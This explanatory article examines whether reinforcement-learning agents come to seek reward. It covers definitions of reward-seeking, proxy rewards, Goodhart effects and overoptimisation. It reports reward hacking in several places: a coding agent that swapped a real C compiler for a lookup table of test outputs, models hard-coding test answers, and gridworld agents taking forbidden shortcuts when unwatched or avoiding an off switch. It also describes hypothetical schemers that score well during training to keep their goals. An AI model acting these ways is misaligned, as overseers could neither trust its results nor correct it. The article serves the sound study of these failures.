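# Should AI agents be built to seek reward?

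## What reward is, and what it means to seek it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and chess, robot arms that grasp objects and, more recently, the language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. The score is called reward. In ordinary speech a reward is something its recipient wants, but some programs trained with reward may want it and others may not. To tell which do, we need to know how the score affects a program during training.

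### How reward trains a policy

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything outside its decision-making, including its body if it has one. At each step the agent receives an observation and produces an action. Its policy is the mapping from observations to actions, such as from a board position to a move or from a series of words to the next word. In a modern system the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts.

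Reward is the number that the training process assigns to behaviour and uses to decide which behaviour to reinforce. A good action may pay off only later, so the theory looks past the next reward to the return, which is the sum of all the rewards that follow, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, an immediate reward of 1 counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 0.35. In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx gives the textbook idealisation, in which a perfect reinforcement learner maximises the expected value of this sum. The value is "expected" because chance affects what happens.

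Many tasks give a reward only at the end. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes how AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, received 0 at every move until the last, and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. The actions that share one reward make up an episode, so an episode for AlphaZero was a whole game.

Language models fit the same scheme. Developers first train the network to predict the next word on a large body of text, then apply reinforcement learning. Each word the model writes is an action, and an episode is typically one complete answer or one complete attempt at a longer task. A grader then scores the episode. For programming tasks, the grader is often a test suite, a set of automatic checks that runs the model's code and gives reward if the checks pass. No such check exists for whether an answer is helpful or tactful, so developers commonly use a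 reward model, a second neural network that has learned from human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer. People can also do the grading themselves.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes several stages between a model's behaviour and the change in its weights. Sensors or logs record what the model did, an evaluator turns the record into a number, a computer stores the number, and the training algorithm uses it to update the weights. During ordinary training these stages are correlated. If the record makes a coffee robot's coffee look good, the evaluator scores it highly and the algorithm reinforces whatever the robot did. But that correlation could break, and an agent that cared about one stage would then behave differently from one that cared about another.

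The final stage is simple enough to do by hand. Take a policy with two actions, left and right, and a single weight θ, called a logit, which fixes the probability p of going left:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

With θ at 0, p is 0.5. Suppose the policy happens to go left and the grader awards a reward of 1. A policy-gradient method, the family of algorithms most used on language models, shifts θ in whichever direction makes the action just taken more probable, and scales the shift by the reward:

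new θ = old θ + step size × reward × slope of log p

The slope of log p with respect to θ is 1 − p, or 0.5 here. With a step size of 0.1 and a reward of 1, the logit θ rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and p rises from 0.5 to about 0.512. A reward of 0 would have left both unchanged. After a hundred turns to the left, each with a reward of 1, p is about 0.9.

Reward appears in this calculation only in the update rule. The policy has one weight and no input that carries the score, so nothing inside it represents reward. The trained policy goes left nine times in ten, but it cannot be doing so for the sake of reward. A network with billions of weights is large enough to represent reward and may come to do so, but the update does not automatically produce that representation.

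Some algorithms do build in an estimate of reward. They keep a value function V, which records how much future reward the agent expects from each situation, and correct it after every step by the size of the surprise:

δ = [r + V(s′)] − V(s)

In de Font-Reaulx's example, a mouse hears a sound (the situation s) and then finds cheese (s′), which gives a reward of 1. If the mouse expected nothing, δ is 1, the value of the sound goes up by that amount, and from then on the sound predicts something good. Here a quantity inside the learner does track future reward. De Font-Reaulx uses the example to distinguish two roles that standard theory gives to one number: the signal that updates the learner, and the target the learner tries to attain. He thinks these roles are separate in animals, whose reward signals he takes to be only evidence about some further quantity that the mind is trying to estimate.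 That claim about animals is contested, but the distinction holds for any learner. In the two-action policy, for instance, reward updates the learner without being a target it tries to attain.

### What reward can specify and what it can produce

Two well-known hypotheses may seem to close this gap. The older is the reward hypothesis. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that everything people mean by "goals and purposes" can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Whether that is true depends on what a goal is. If a goal is just a fixed way of behaving, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022). If the agent receives +1 whenever it takes the desired action and −1 whenever it does not, the desired behaviour maximises the reward.

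Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, chose a more demanding reading. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. They then prove that a reward that depends only on the latest step can capture such preferences exactly when the preferences obey five axioms. The first four come from the classical theory of rational choice:

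- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: preferences never run in a circle.
- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still prefers it when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
- Continuity: for any middling option, some gamble between a better and a worse one is exactly as good.

Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom about time. Putting the same experience at the start of two histories may change the preference between them only by shrinking its strength by a discount factor.

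*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) stresses that anyone who writes down a reward function of this kind has accepted all five conditions, knowingly or not, and so has given up goals that involve values with no common scale. For example, a designer who thinks that justice and mercy sometimes cannot be ranked against each other cannot express that view in a reward function.

All of this concerns what a designer can express. Bowling and colleagues separately consider the case where a designer has the preferences and someone or something else does the learning, which they note is often how it works in practice. In that case, their theorem guarantees that a suitable reward exists for the designer's goal, but it guarantees nothing about the learner's goal.

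The second, bolder hypothesis comes from Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, who propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can all be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They argue that even a simple reward can demand many abilities in a complex world. To do really well, an agent that gets +1 for every round pebble it collects would have to recognise pebbles, find its way to beaches, understand tides, persuade people to help and perhaps set up a company. On this view, general intelligence would emerge from maximising almost any reward in a rich enough environment. They distinguish this from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals that rewards can represent rather than the abilities an agent would develop by pursuing one of them. They offer their hypothesis as a conjecture and do not guarantee how fast an agent would learn. A published reply was titled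 *Scalar reward is not enough*.

If they are right, the result is a very capable pebble collector, but what drives it remains an open question. Silver and colleagues say that they set aside the nature of the agent and study the problem it has to solve. Carlsmith uses a similar case to show why the question stays open. If a model is rewarded for picking up gold coins in a training environment where coins are the only gold objects, at least three different agents would earn full marks: one that wants gold coins, one that wants gold things of any kind, and one that wants the reward. ("Wants" is shorthand here for whatever in the trained network steers its choices from one situation to the next.) Because all three earn the same score, training based only on the score can't distinguish them.

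### Defining the reward-seeker

The third of those agents is the one at issue, and researchers have defined it in more than one way. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) offers a behavioural test. An agent counts as a "reward optimizer" if, besides getting a lot of reward, it reliably picks reward without the task over the task without reward. Turner's example is a person who can either eat a pizza and get none of the reward signal that eating normally sets off in the brain, or get the signal and no pizza. The reward optimizer takes the signal. Turner makes it explicit that an agent could pass without containing any representation of reward and without running any search for it. What matters is which option it takes. (He goes on to argue that training does not generally produce agents like this.)

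*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a later joint study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking by what happens inside the model. Under this definition, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that it has a representation of its grader and its beliefs about what that grader favours guide what it does, so high scores alone are not enough. The "grader" can be the scorer in training, an evaluation before release or a monitor in deployment, which the study acknowledges is broader than earlier usage.

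If a model meets the inner condition, changing what it believes about the grader should change its behaviour, and their experiments rest on this prediction. But such a change doesn't by itself show that the model is a reward-seeker. Suppose a model comes to believe that its grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and starts writing them. It may be serving the grader, or it may have inferred that graders tend to reward what users like and be serving the users. Only a case where the model believes the grader rewards the opposite of what users like can distinguish the two. The definition therefore needs a clause about conflict. A reward-seeker is an agent whose choices depend on what it believes will earn reward, even when that conflicts with what its designers intend.

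An agent can meet either definition without meeting the other. One that presses its own reward button out of blind habit, with no beliefs about reward, could meet Turner's definition but not Højmark and colleagues'. Another model might use its beliefs about the grader to decide small matters of coding style, yet never sacrifice the task for the score. It would seek reward a little by Højmark and colleagues' measure, but would not be a reward optimizer by Turner's. Thinking about the grader is not enough to make a model a reward seeker, because it can work out exactly what its overseers are checking and then ignore or defy them.

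Turner's test is practical because an observer only needs to watch the agent. The belief-based definition also requires someone to find out or alter what the model believes. The extra work is worthwhile because, if an agent acts on its beliefs about the grader, an observer who knows those beliefs can predict how it will behave under a new grader or one that has stopped working.

Because the belief-based definition is a matter of degree, it also allows a model to be more of a reward-seeker in one setting than in another. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that relies on rules of thumb about what satisfies users in ordinary chat, but reasons explicitly about graders when it gets a long programming task that resembles its training. This difference makes sense because training reinforces whatever worked in the situations where it worked, and coding tasks contain many more hints about what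 the grader checks than a conversation about holiday plans does. Højmark and colleagues therefore treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a specified range of inputs, so the question of whether a model is a reward-seeker is, strictly, incomplete unless it specifies that range.

### Reward as an end and reward as a means

An agent may seek reward for its own sake, which is called terminal reward-seeking, or as a means to something else, which is called instrumental reward-seeking. Carlsmith compares the two to employees who want good performance reviews. One simply values good reviews, while the other wants them in order to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house.

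An AI system's further aim in seeking reward could be harmless. Carlsmith imagines a model that wants the people who built it to get raises and knows that its high scores will help. He worries about models that pursue reward as a route to power, which he calls schemers. Training modifies a model when it scores badly, and may change its goals, so a model with goals of its own may try to score well to keep them. In a toy example he takes from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, a robot that wants to reach location B obediently goes to location A during training, then heads for B once nobody can modify it. Carlsmith says that the example was hypothetical when he wrote, with no naturally arising case on record.

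He also limits the terminal kind to reward on the current episode. Unlike an agent that wants as much reward as possible over all time, an agent that cares only about this episode has no reason to give up some reward now for more control later. The length of an episode here depends on how far ahead the training algorithm pushes the model to look, so it may be longer than what engineers call an episode.

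Højmark and colleagues leave the distinction between instrumental and terminal reward seekers out of their definition because the two look alike while oversight is in place. But an instrumental seeker has no reason to keep satisfying graders once they can no longer affect anything it cares about. A terminal seeker with no grader has lost what it was tracking, and it is hard to predict what it would do then. Carlsmith notes that real systems may well mix motives, pursuing partly the task, partly the score and partly something else.

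### A thermostat, a student and a reflex

Seeking reward has to mean more than behaving in a way that can be described as maximising a number, because such descriptions are easy to produce. A thermostat set to 20 °C turns the heating on when its sensor reads low, and anyone can write a reward function that it maximises, using the same +1 and −1 trick that makes the reward hypothesis trivial for fixed behaviour. The thermostat does not meet Turner's test for reward-seeking, though it can seem to if a candle under the sensor keeps the heating off while the room goes cold. That looks like getting the score without doing the task, but the thermostat does not choose between a warm room and a high reading, and the reading is not reward, because no training process uses it to reinforce anything. The belief-based definition excludes the thermostat more clearly, since it has no grader and no beliefs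 about one. Patrick Butlin argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023) that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency, and that those which use a model of the world to search ahead can act for reasons in a reasonable sense of the phrase. The thermostat does not learn or search ahead, so neither argument applies to it.

A student who wants good grades is the clearest example of a reward-seeker. She knows which topics come up in the exam and which phrases please the examiner, and she revises with these in mind. If she learned tomorrow that the exam would skip a chapter, she would skip it too, even though her teacher wanted her to read it. That dependence makes her a reward-seeker on the belief-based definition. If she would choose the top mark over the knowledge when she could have only one, she also passes Turner's test. Her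 motive may be terminal (she likes being top of the class) or instrumental (she needs a university place). She may seek grades in chemistry but read history because she loves it. She also need not cheat. As long as the exam is good and she cannot see a way round it, she learns the chemistry, and her teacher cannot distinguish her from a classmate who is fascinated by it. Another classmate shows why the conflict clause matters. He also reads the marking scheme closely, but only to find out what the teacher thinks is important, and he follows the teacher when the two diverge.

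The hardest case is a model that hard-codes test answers by reflex. Suppose that during training on programming tasks, it sometimes skipped the work and wrote in the exact outputs the tests expected. The tests passed, the updates strengthened the habit, and the model now does this whenever a problem looks difficult. This is specification gaming, which means scoring well on the stated reward while failing to do what the designers wanted. People who work on language models usually call it reward hacking. Judged by that habit alone, the model picks reward over the task, but it may hold no view about graders at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), OpenAI's shorter account of the same research, similarly describes how a model could learn a narrow rule of always marking difficult tests as "skip" without ever reasoning about reward. Højmark and colleagues do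 not count such a model as a reward-seeker. For the same reason, they exclude the boat in the video game CoastRunners, which a learning program steered in endless loops to hit targets for points instead of finishing the race.

We can distinguish a reflex to hard-code answers from a disposition to seek reward by changing what the model believes about grading. If it becomes convinced that a human will read the code and give hard-coded answers zero, a reward-seeker will stop hard-coding, but a model acting on reflex will continue because it wasn't doing it for the score. Turner's word "reliably" supports this distinction, since a reflex works only where training formed it and would miss a new opportunity to collect reward in another way. Højmark and colleagues concede that the boundary is not sharp. Awareness of being in training comes in degrees, and a model may have a half-formed concept of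 "what passes here" that is more than a reflex but less than a belief about a grader.

We don't yet know whether training by reward produces reward-seeking in agents whose designers never asked for it. Whether designers should ever want this is also an open question, since an agent that follows its grader is only as good as that grader.

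## Specification gaming and the failure of proxy rewards

Graders usually check only part of what designers care about. A test suite runs a program on only some inputs, and a reward model predicts which answers people will like, which may not be the answers that help them. A proxy reward is a measurable reward that designers use in place of their intended objective and that matches it only imperfectly. This mismatch makes specification gaming possible. Specification gaming results from a flawed reward, whereas in goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct but the agent learns to pursue something else.

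OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, and trained the agent to maximise it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, reaching each just as it reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

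Specification gaming now also occurs in coding agents, where more is at stake. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite that checks features one at a time. A hidden suite then tests the same features in combination, as real use would, without adding any requirement. A program that meets the specification should pass both suites, so the gap between the two pass rates measures how far the agent has satisfied the visible tests at the expense of the task.

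One task was to write a compiler for the programming language C. An agent running OpenAI's Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure controlling the agent's run picked candidates by their visible score, so it chose the lookup program over the real compiler.

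### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimising a proxy could ever make behaviour worse. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) for its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

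A proxy reward and a true reward are a hackable pair if some change of policy raises one while lowering the other. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task scores 0.6 on the tests and has a true value of 0.6 to the user, while hard-coding the expected outputs scores 1.0 and has a true value of 0. Switching from the honest attempt to hard-coding raises the proxy by 0.4 and lowers the true value by 0.6, so this pair is hackable.

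A proxy that simplifies the true reward can still be hackable, depending on what it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Any two rooms include at least one that is rewarded, so a plan that cleans fewer rooms never scores higher than one that cleans more.

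The safety disappears once the robot can act at random. A fixed plan of cleaning just the attic and bedroom is worth 2 on both measures. A random policy that cleans the whole house five times out of six and otherwise does nothing is worth 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 to the owner on average, but earns only 5/6 × 2 ≈ 1.67 on the proxy. Switching from the random policy to the fixed plan therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true value.

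Skalse and colleagues prove that a proxy reward can be hacked whenever it ranks any policies differently from the true reward, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks all policies equally. This result holds over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that choose their actions with any probabilities.

The result is so strong because expected return is a weighted sum. To calculate it, count how often the policy takes each action in each situation (with later occasions counting for less), multiply each count by the reward for that action, and add up. A gamble between two policies therefore scores the average of their scores, weighted by the odds. Any other policy scores the same as some gamble between the best policy and the worst. If the odds of that gamble differ between the true reward and the proxy, a gamble with odds in between scores higher than the policy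 on one measure and lower on the other. For the cleaning robot, two clean rooms are equivalent to a two-thirds chance of a clean house by the owner's values, but to a certainty of one by the proxy. A five-sixths chance of a clean house therefore scores higher than two clean rooms by the owner's values and lower by the proxy. This argument covers policies that randomise once, at the start. Skalse and colleagues use a harder argument for policies that randomise afresh at each step, and show that the result still holds among only the policies near the top of the proxy's ranking, or among only nearly deterministic ones.

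A finite list of policies, such as all the fixed plans the robot could follow, leaves out the in-between gambles. Skalse and colleagues show that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists, provided that the policies do not all behave alike. To find one, they gradually change the true reward until two policies that differed in value become tied, stopping before any pair swaps places. But the proxy must be chosen carefully, since the test score is hackable even when the only two policies are honest work and hard-coding.

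Language models are stochastic policies, since they choose each word by probability. But a proxy reward for a language model does not necessarily lead to disaster. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward in both directions. A dishwashing robot that could in principle solve climate change would get a low proxy reward for it, but no one needs to worry that training will stumble on that policy. A proxy also counts as hackable if a bad change merely exists, and whether training finds that change depends on how it searches and for how long.

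### Why more optimisation makes things worse

The programming example shows how a search finds the bad change. Early in training, the policy may write poor code, so that an honest attempt scores 0.2 on the tests and has a true value of 0.2. As the policy learns to program, both numbers rise to 0.6, so the tests appear to be a good measure. If honest attempts then stop improving, the policy can only score higher by hard-coding the answers to the tests.

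Suppose the model hard-codes in one attempt out of a hundred. A simple way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, which draws n attempts and keeps the one that scores highest. With one attempt, the average true value is 0.594. With a hundred, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is hard-coded, and a hard-coded attempt will score highest, so the average true value falls to about 0.22 while the average score rises to about 0.85. With five hundred attempts, the average true value is almost zero, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

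Reinforcement learning changes the model as well. Take the two-action policy from earlier and let p be the probability of hard-coding. The average change in the logit θ at each update is

step size × p(1 − p) × (1.0 − 0.6)

The true values of 0.6 and 0 do not appear in this expression, so they do nothing to slow the drift towards hard-coding. The drift also speeds up. As p rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the average change grows about 25-fold, from 0.004 to 0.1 times the step size. A habit can therefore stay rare for a long time and then quickly become dominant. Skalse and colleagues point to earlier experiments with this pattern, in which the proxy and true rewards rose together until the true reward suddenly collapsed.

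The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains it geometrically. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, the same counts whose weighted sum is the expected return. The points for all possible policies fill a solid shape with flat faces. A reward is a direction, and a policy's expected return is how far its point lies in that direction. Training on the proxy moves the point in whichever direction raises the proxy return fastest while keeping the point within the shape.

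A two-dimensional example shows what goes wrong. Suppose the proxy points due east and the true reward points north-east, 45 degrees away. In the middle of the shape, the policy moves east, and every step of length 1 adds 1 to the proxy and about 0.71 to the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches an edge, which we can suppose runs 60 degrees south of east. It can still raise the proxy by 0.5 per step by sliding along the edge. But the edge is at 105 degrees to the true reward, so each step now lowers the true reward by about 0.26. More optimisation brings the policy to more edges, and each turns it further from its original direction. The true reward is less likely to fall when the proxy is closer to it, and for some shapes it never falls.

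Karwowski and colleagues also use this picture to derive a rule for when to stop training. The designer needs an upper limit on the angle θ between the proxy and the true reward, and should stop training as soon as the proxy gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its largest possible rate of gain. With a limit of 45 degrees, sin θ is 0.71. The rate along the edge is 0.5, so training stops at the edge, just before the true reward would fall. This rule is the best available in the worst case, but it is pessimistic. If the true reward had pointed south-east, also 45 degrees from the proxy, moving along the edge would have increased it quickly.

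They tested both ideas in small artificial environments, such as grids and randomly generated mazes of states, with pairs of rewards at varying angles. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, but this figure depends on how they drew the rewards and is not an estimate for commercial systems. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it also reduced the reward by between 10 and 44 per cent on average, depending on the environment. In practice, the larger difficulty is choosing θ, because a designer who sets this limit too low loses the guarantee, and estimating the angle well requires an independent way to judge the true reward.

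### The over-optimisation curve in language models

No one can draw this shape for a language model, but researchers can measure the rise and fall directly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did so by replacing human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model, which served as the true reward and supplied the preference labels. The researchers trained separate proxy reward models on those labels, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model.

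They plotted the gold score against how far the optimised policy had moved from where it started. Their measure of movement was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and d stands for its square root. For best-of-n sampling the gold score followed a curve of the form

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants fitted to the data. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the true reward is 1.6 when d is 2, peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, drops back to 1.6 when d is 8, and is zero when d is 10. At that point the optimisation has undone all its own good work. A developer who sees only the proxy score has no warning at 5, because the proxy goes on rising.

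Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula, with log d in place of d inside the brackets, and needed a larger KL divergence for the same effect. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict the gold score. Larger policies did not solve the problem. They started out better and gained less from optimisation, but their gold scores peaked at about the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

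The same curve appears without a separate reward model. Newer methods called direct alignment algorithms train a policy directly on people's choices between answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fitted these methods, using another model's judgement of which answers won in place of true reward. Where there is a reward model, developers can retrain it on fresh feedback during training. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimisation, but each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

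The main revision concerns how much data it takes to optimise safely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Up to about log M, more optimisation pays. Beyond it, the comparisons do not hold enough information to tell good answers from answers that merely look good to the proxy. The logarithm makes this expensive: doubling the allowance means squaring the data, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million, and even then the gain rises by only about 40 per cent. Aouad and colleagues checked the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted closely. They have yet to test it with human preferences.

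The true reward does not always peak during training, either. *Better Call Reward* (2026) studied models trained for legal reasoning with a proxy that rewarded surface features of an answer. It reports that the proxy rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training while the true reward stayed near zero, with almost no correlation between the two. There was no good point at which to stop, so stopping early would only have saved money.

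The obvious remedy for coding agents is more and better tests, but these have had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added tests that combined features, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler it grew by 25 points, as the agent struggled to meet more demands on tightly connected code. Longer searches did not close the gap either, and the worst cases often became worse. More capable models had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had some.

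### When a proxy rewards the means

All these results take the difference between proxy and true reward as given. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies one common way the difference arises. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In that second case, an assistant that mistakes the means for the end will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

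Marklund and colleagues built a small example with three states in which that mistake is as bad as possible, although one might expect rewarding useful steps to help by guiding an agent towards the goal. The common state gives a reward of 0, and the agent usually has to wait there a long time before it can leave. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 but leads to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and then returns the agent to the common state. The best policy is to keep cycling through the three states, and the worst is to stay in the instrumental state for ever, getting −1 at every step.

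Suppose the proxy matches the true reward everywhere except in the instrumental state, where it gives M/20 because that state is on the way to something good. If M is 1,000 and the wait averages 100 steps, one trip round takes about 102 steps and yields 1,050 on the proxy, or about 10 per step. Staying in the instrumental state yields 50 per step, so an agent that maximises the proxy stays there. Its true reward then averages −1 per step, the worst possible, when going round would have averaged nearly 10.

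The result does not require the fraction to be 1/20. Marklund and colleagues prove that however slight the mixture of means and ends, as long as it stays above some fixed amount, the agent ends up with the worst policy once M is large enough and the wait is long enough. This is possible because the environment's high-reward states are hard to revisit, while some state that leads to them is easy to revisit but gives little reward.

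Learning a reward from human choices tends to produce this mixture. In the usual method, people compare two short clips of behaviour, and the algorithm assumes that they prefer whichever clip contains more reward. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that in a simple case, with unlimited comparisons between single steps, the learned reward is only the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. In an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that led towards a key and then stayed on the top rung.

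The CoastRunners boat fits a similar pattern. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, a reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they take a form that Ng, Harada and Russell worked out in 1999. In that form, the agent gains reward when it reaches a more promising position and loses it again when it leaves, so going in circles earns nothing. The boat kept its reward for every target it hit, so it could earn more by circling.

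Marklund and colleagues proved their theorem only for the three-state example, and they admit that their exact definition of mixing means and ends is probably too narrow for real settings. They use a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder to show how the problem might look in practice. The therapy involves resisting an urge for longer and longer periods. If the learned reward gives credit for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the policy that earns the most reward is to produce short successes indefinitely. A provider would notice and patch this fault, but the same reward might contain others like it.

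### Language models in the gridworlds

It is hard to learn how gaming develops from cases like the lookup-table compiler, because they come from large systems that outsiders can't retrain. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) made this possible to study in small test environments, with nine tasks set on simple grids. In some, the agent sees one reward while a hidden score measures what the designers want. Two standard learning algorithms of the time did well on the visible reward and badly on the hidden score, as expected, because they had no way to learn what it measured.

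In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave these grids to language models as text. They first tested four models without training them on the tasks: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, and two versions of Qwen3-235B, one that reasons at length before answering ("Thinking") and one that does not ("Instruct"). The prompt gave the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves. It did not describe the goal or the rewards, partly to keep the models from recognising a famous safety test and adjusting their behaviour.

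| Task | What could go wrong | GPT-5-mini: observed / hidden | Qwen3 Thinking: observed / hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Taking a forbidden short cut when nobody is watching | 28.1 / 13.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | Making tomatoes look watered | 13.3 / 3.4 | 7.8 / 3.8 |
| Boat Race | Looping over one tile rather than completing laps | 9.4 / 12.7 | 24.1 / 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Avoiding or disabling an off switch | −33.4 / −17.8 | −1.6 / 41.3 |

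In the first two tasks, both models collected much more observed reward than hidden reward. In Boat Race, the gap appears in the record of moves but not in the totals. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow tile for the points, while Qwen3 Thinking drove laps. The high hidden score in Safe Interruptibility was luck. Qwen3 Thinking mistook the tile that could switch it off for something to collect, walked into it, and concluded after being shut down that it had collected the item.

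The models did not know the goal, so some of these failures may reflect ignorance rather than gaming. Çağatan and Zhao tested this by telling Qwen3 Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still well below what the Thinking version achieved without being told. They conclude that an unclear task is not the main cause of the failures. But the 31-point gain from one instruction suggests that the unclear task was a large part of the problem for that model.

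The training experiments are better evidence because the gap between observed and hidden reward emerges during training. Çağatan and Zhao started with four smaller Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, that all did badly on both measures. They trained the models on the observed reward with GRPO, an algorithm that samples several attempts from the same starting point (here, four) and reinforces those that beat the group's average. In Absent Supervisor, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. In Boat Race, the two largest models ended up looping back and forth over one tile, with an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward close to 0.

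More training did not correct this because the models were competent enough to find a decent source of reward at once. They could read the grid and head for the nearest points, so nearly every attempt in a group used the same short cut or loop. GRPO can only reinforce behaviour that turns up in the sample, and the lap-completing policy never did. Çağatan and Zhao tried several changes:

- A related algorithm that assigns credit to single steps rather than whole attempts made no difference, as there were no good steps to credit.
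- Prompts that urged the model to explore delayed the short cut but did not prevent it.
- Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two had no effect.
- A bonus for randomness was either too weak to matter or strong enough to turn the output into nonsense.

Training worked well on Distributional Shift, where the observed reward is also the true one and the agent must cope with a changed layout, so the method could teach these models a grid task. However, the 14-billion-parameter runs on Absent Supervisor and Boat Race stopped early for lack of money, and the sampling groups of four were small. With much wider sampling, the models might still find the laps.

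### Gaming a proxy without wanting reward

In Boat Race, completing laps would have earned about 50 in observed reward, more than twice what the trained models got from their loop. This matters for interpreting all these cases, because an agent that wanted reward and understood the track would have completed laps. These models kept repeating behavior that had been rewarded in the past.

The same caution applies to the other examples. In best-of-n sampling, no part of the model needs to represent a score, since the selection happens outside it. The policy with one logit shifts towards hard-coding although it is too simple to represent reward. Most of the gaps that Zhao and colleagues found had a more mundane cause than the lookup table. Agents that built a database wrote separate code for each feature, and each piece passed its own test. One such database passed every visible test but only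 35 per cent of the hidden ones, because the pieces could not work together. Zhao and colleagues found deliberate exploits to be rare, and do not count this case as one.

Other behaviour looks more like reward-seeking. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) catalogues ways that coding agents game their graders, such as weakening the tests or writing code that responds to the names of test files. It also includes agents that reason about hidden tests and the grader when deciding what to submit, so their beliefs about the grader help shape the code. But such an agent is a reward-seeker only if it would do what the grader rewards even when its designers intended something else, and one submission is rarely enough to tell.

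The absence of gaming also does not show that an agent isn't seeking reward, as the example of the student with a good exam illustrated. A count of how often models cheat, such as the one the evaluation organisation METR has collected for leading models, therefore reflects both how weak the graders are and how the models tend to behave. It does not show whether the models seek reward.

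## Why training by reward does not settle what an agent wants

An agent can receive the correct reward in every episode of training and still learn to pursue something its designers never wanted. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of it.

### The wrong goal from a correct reward

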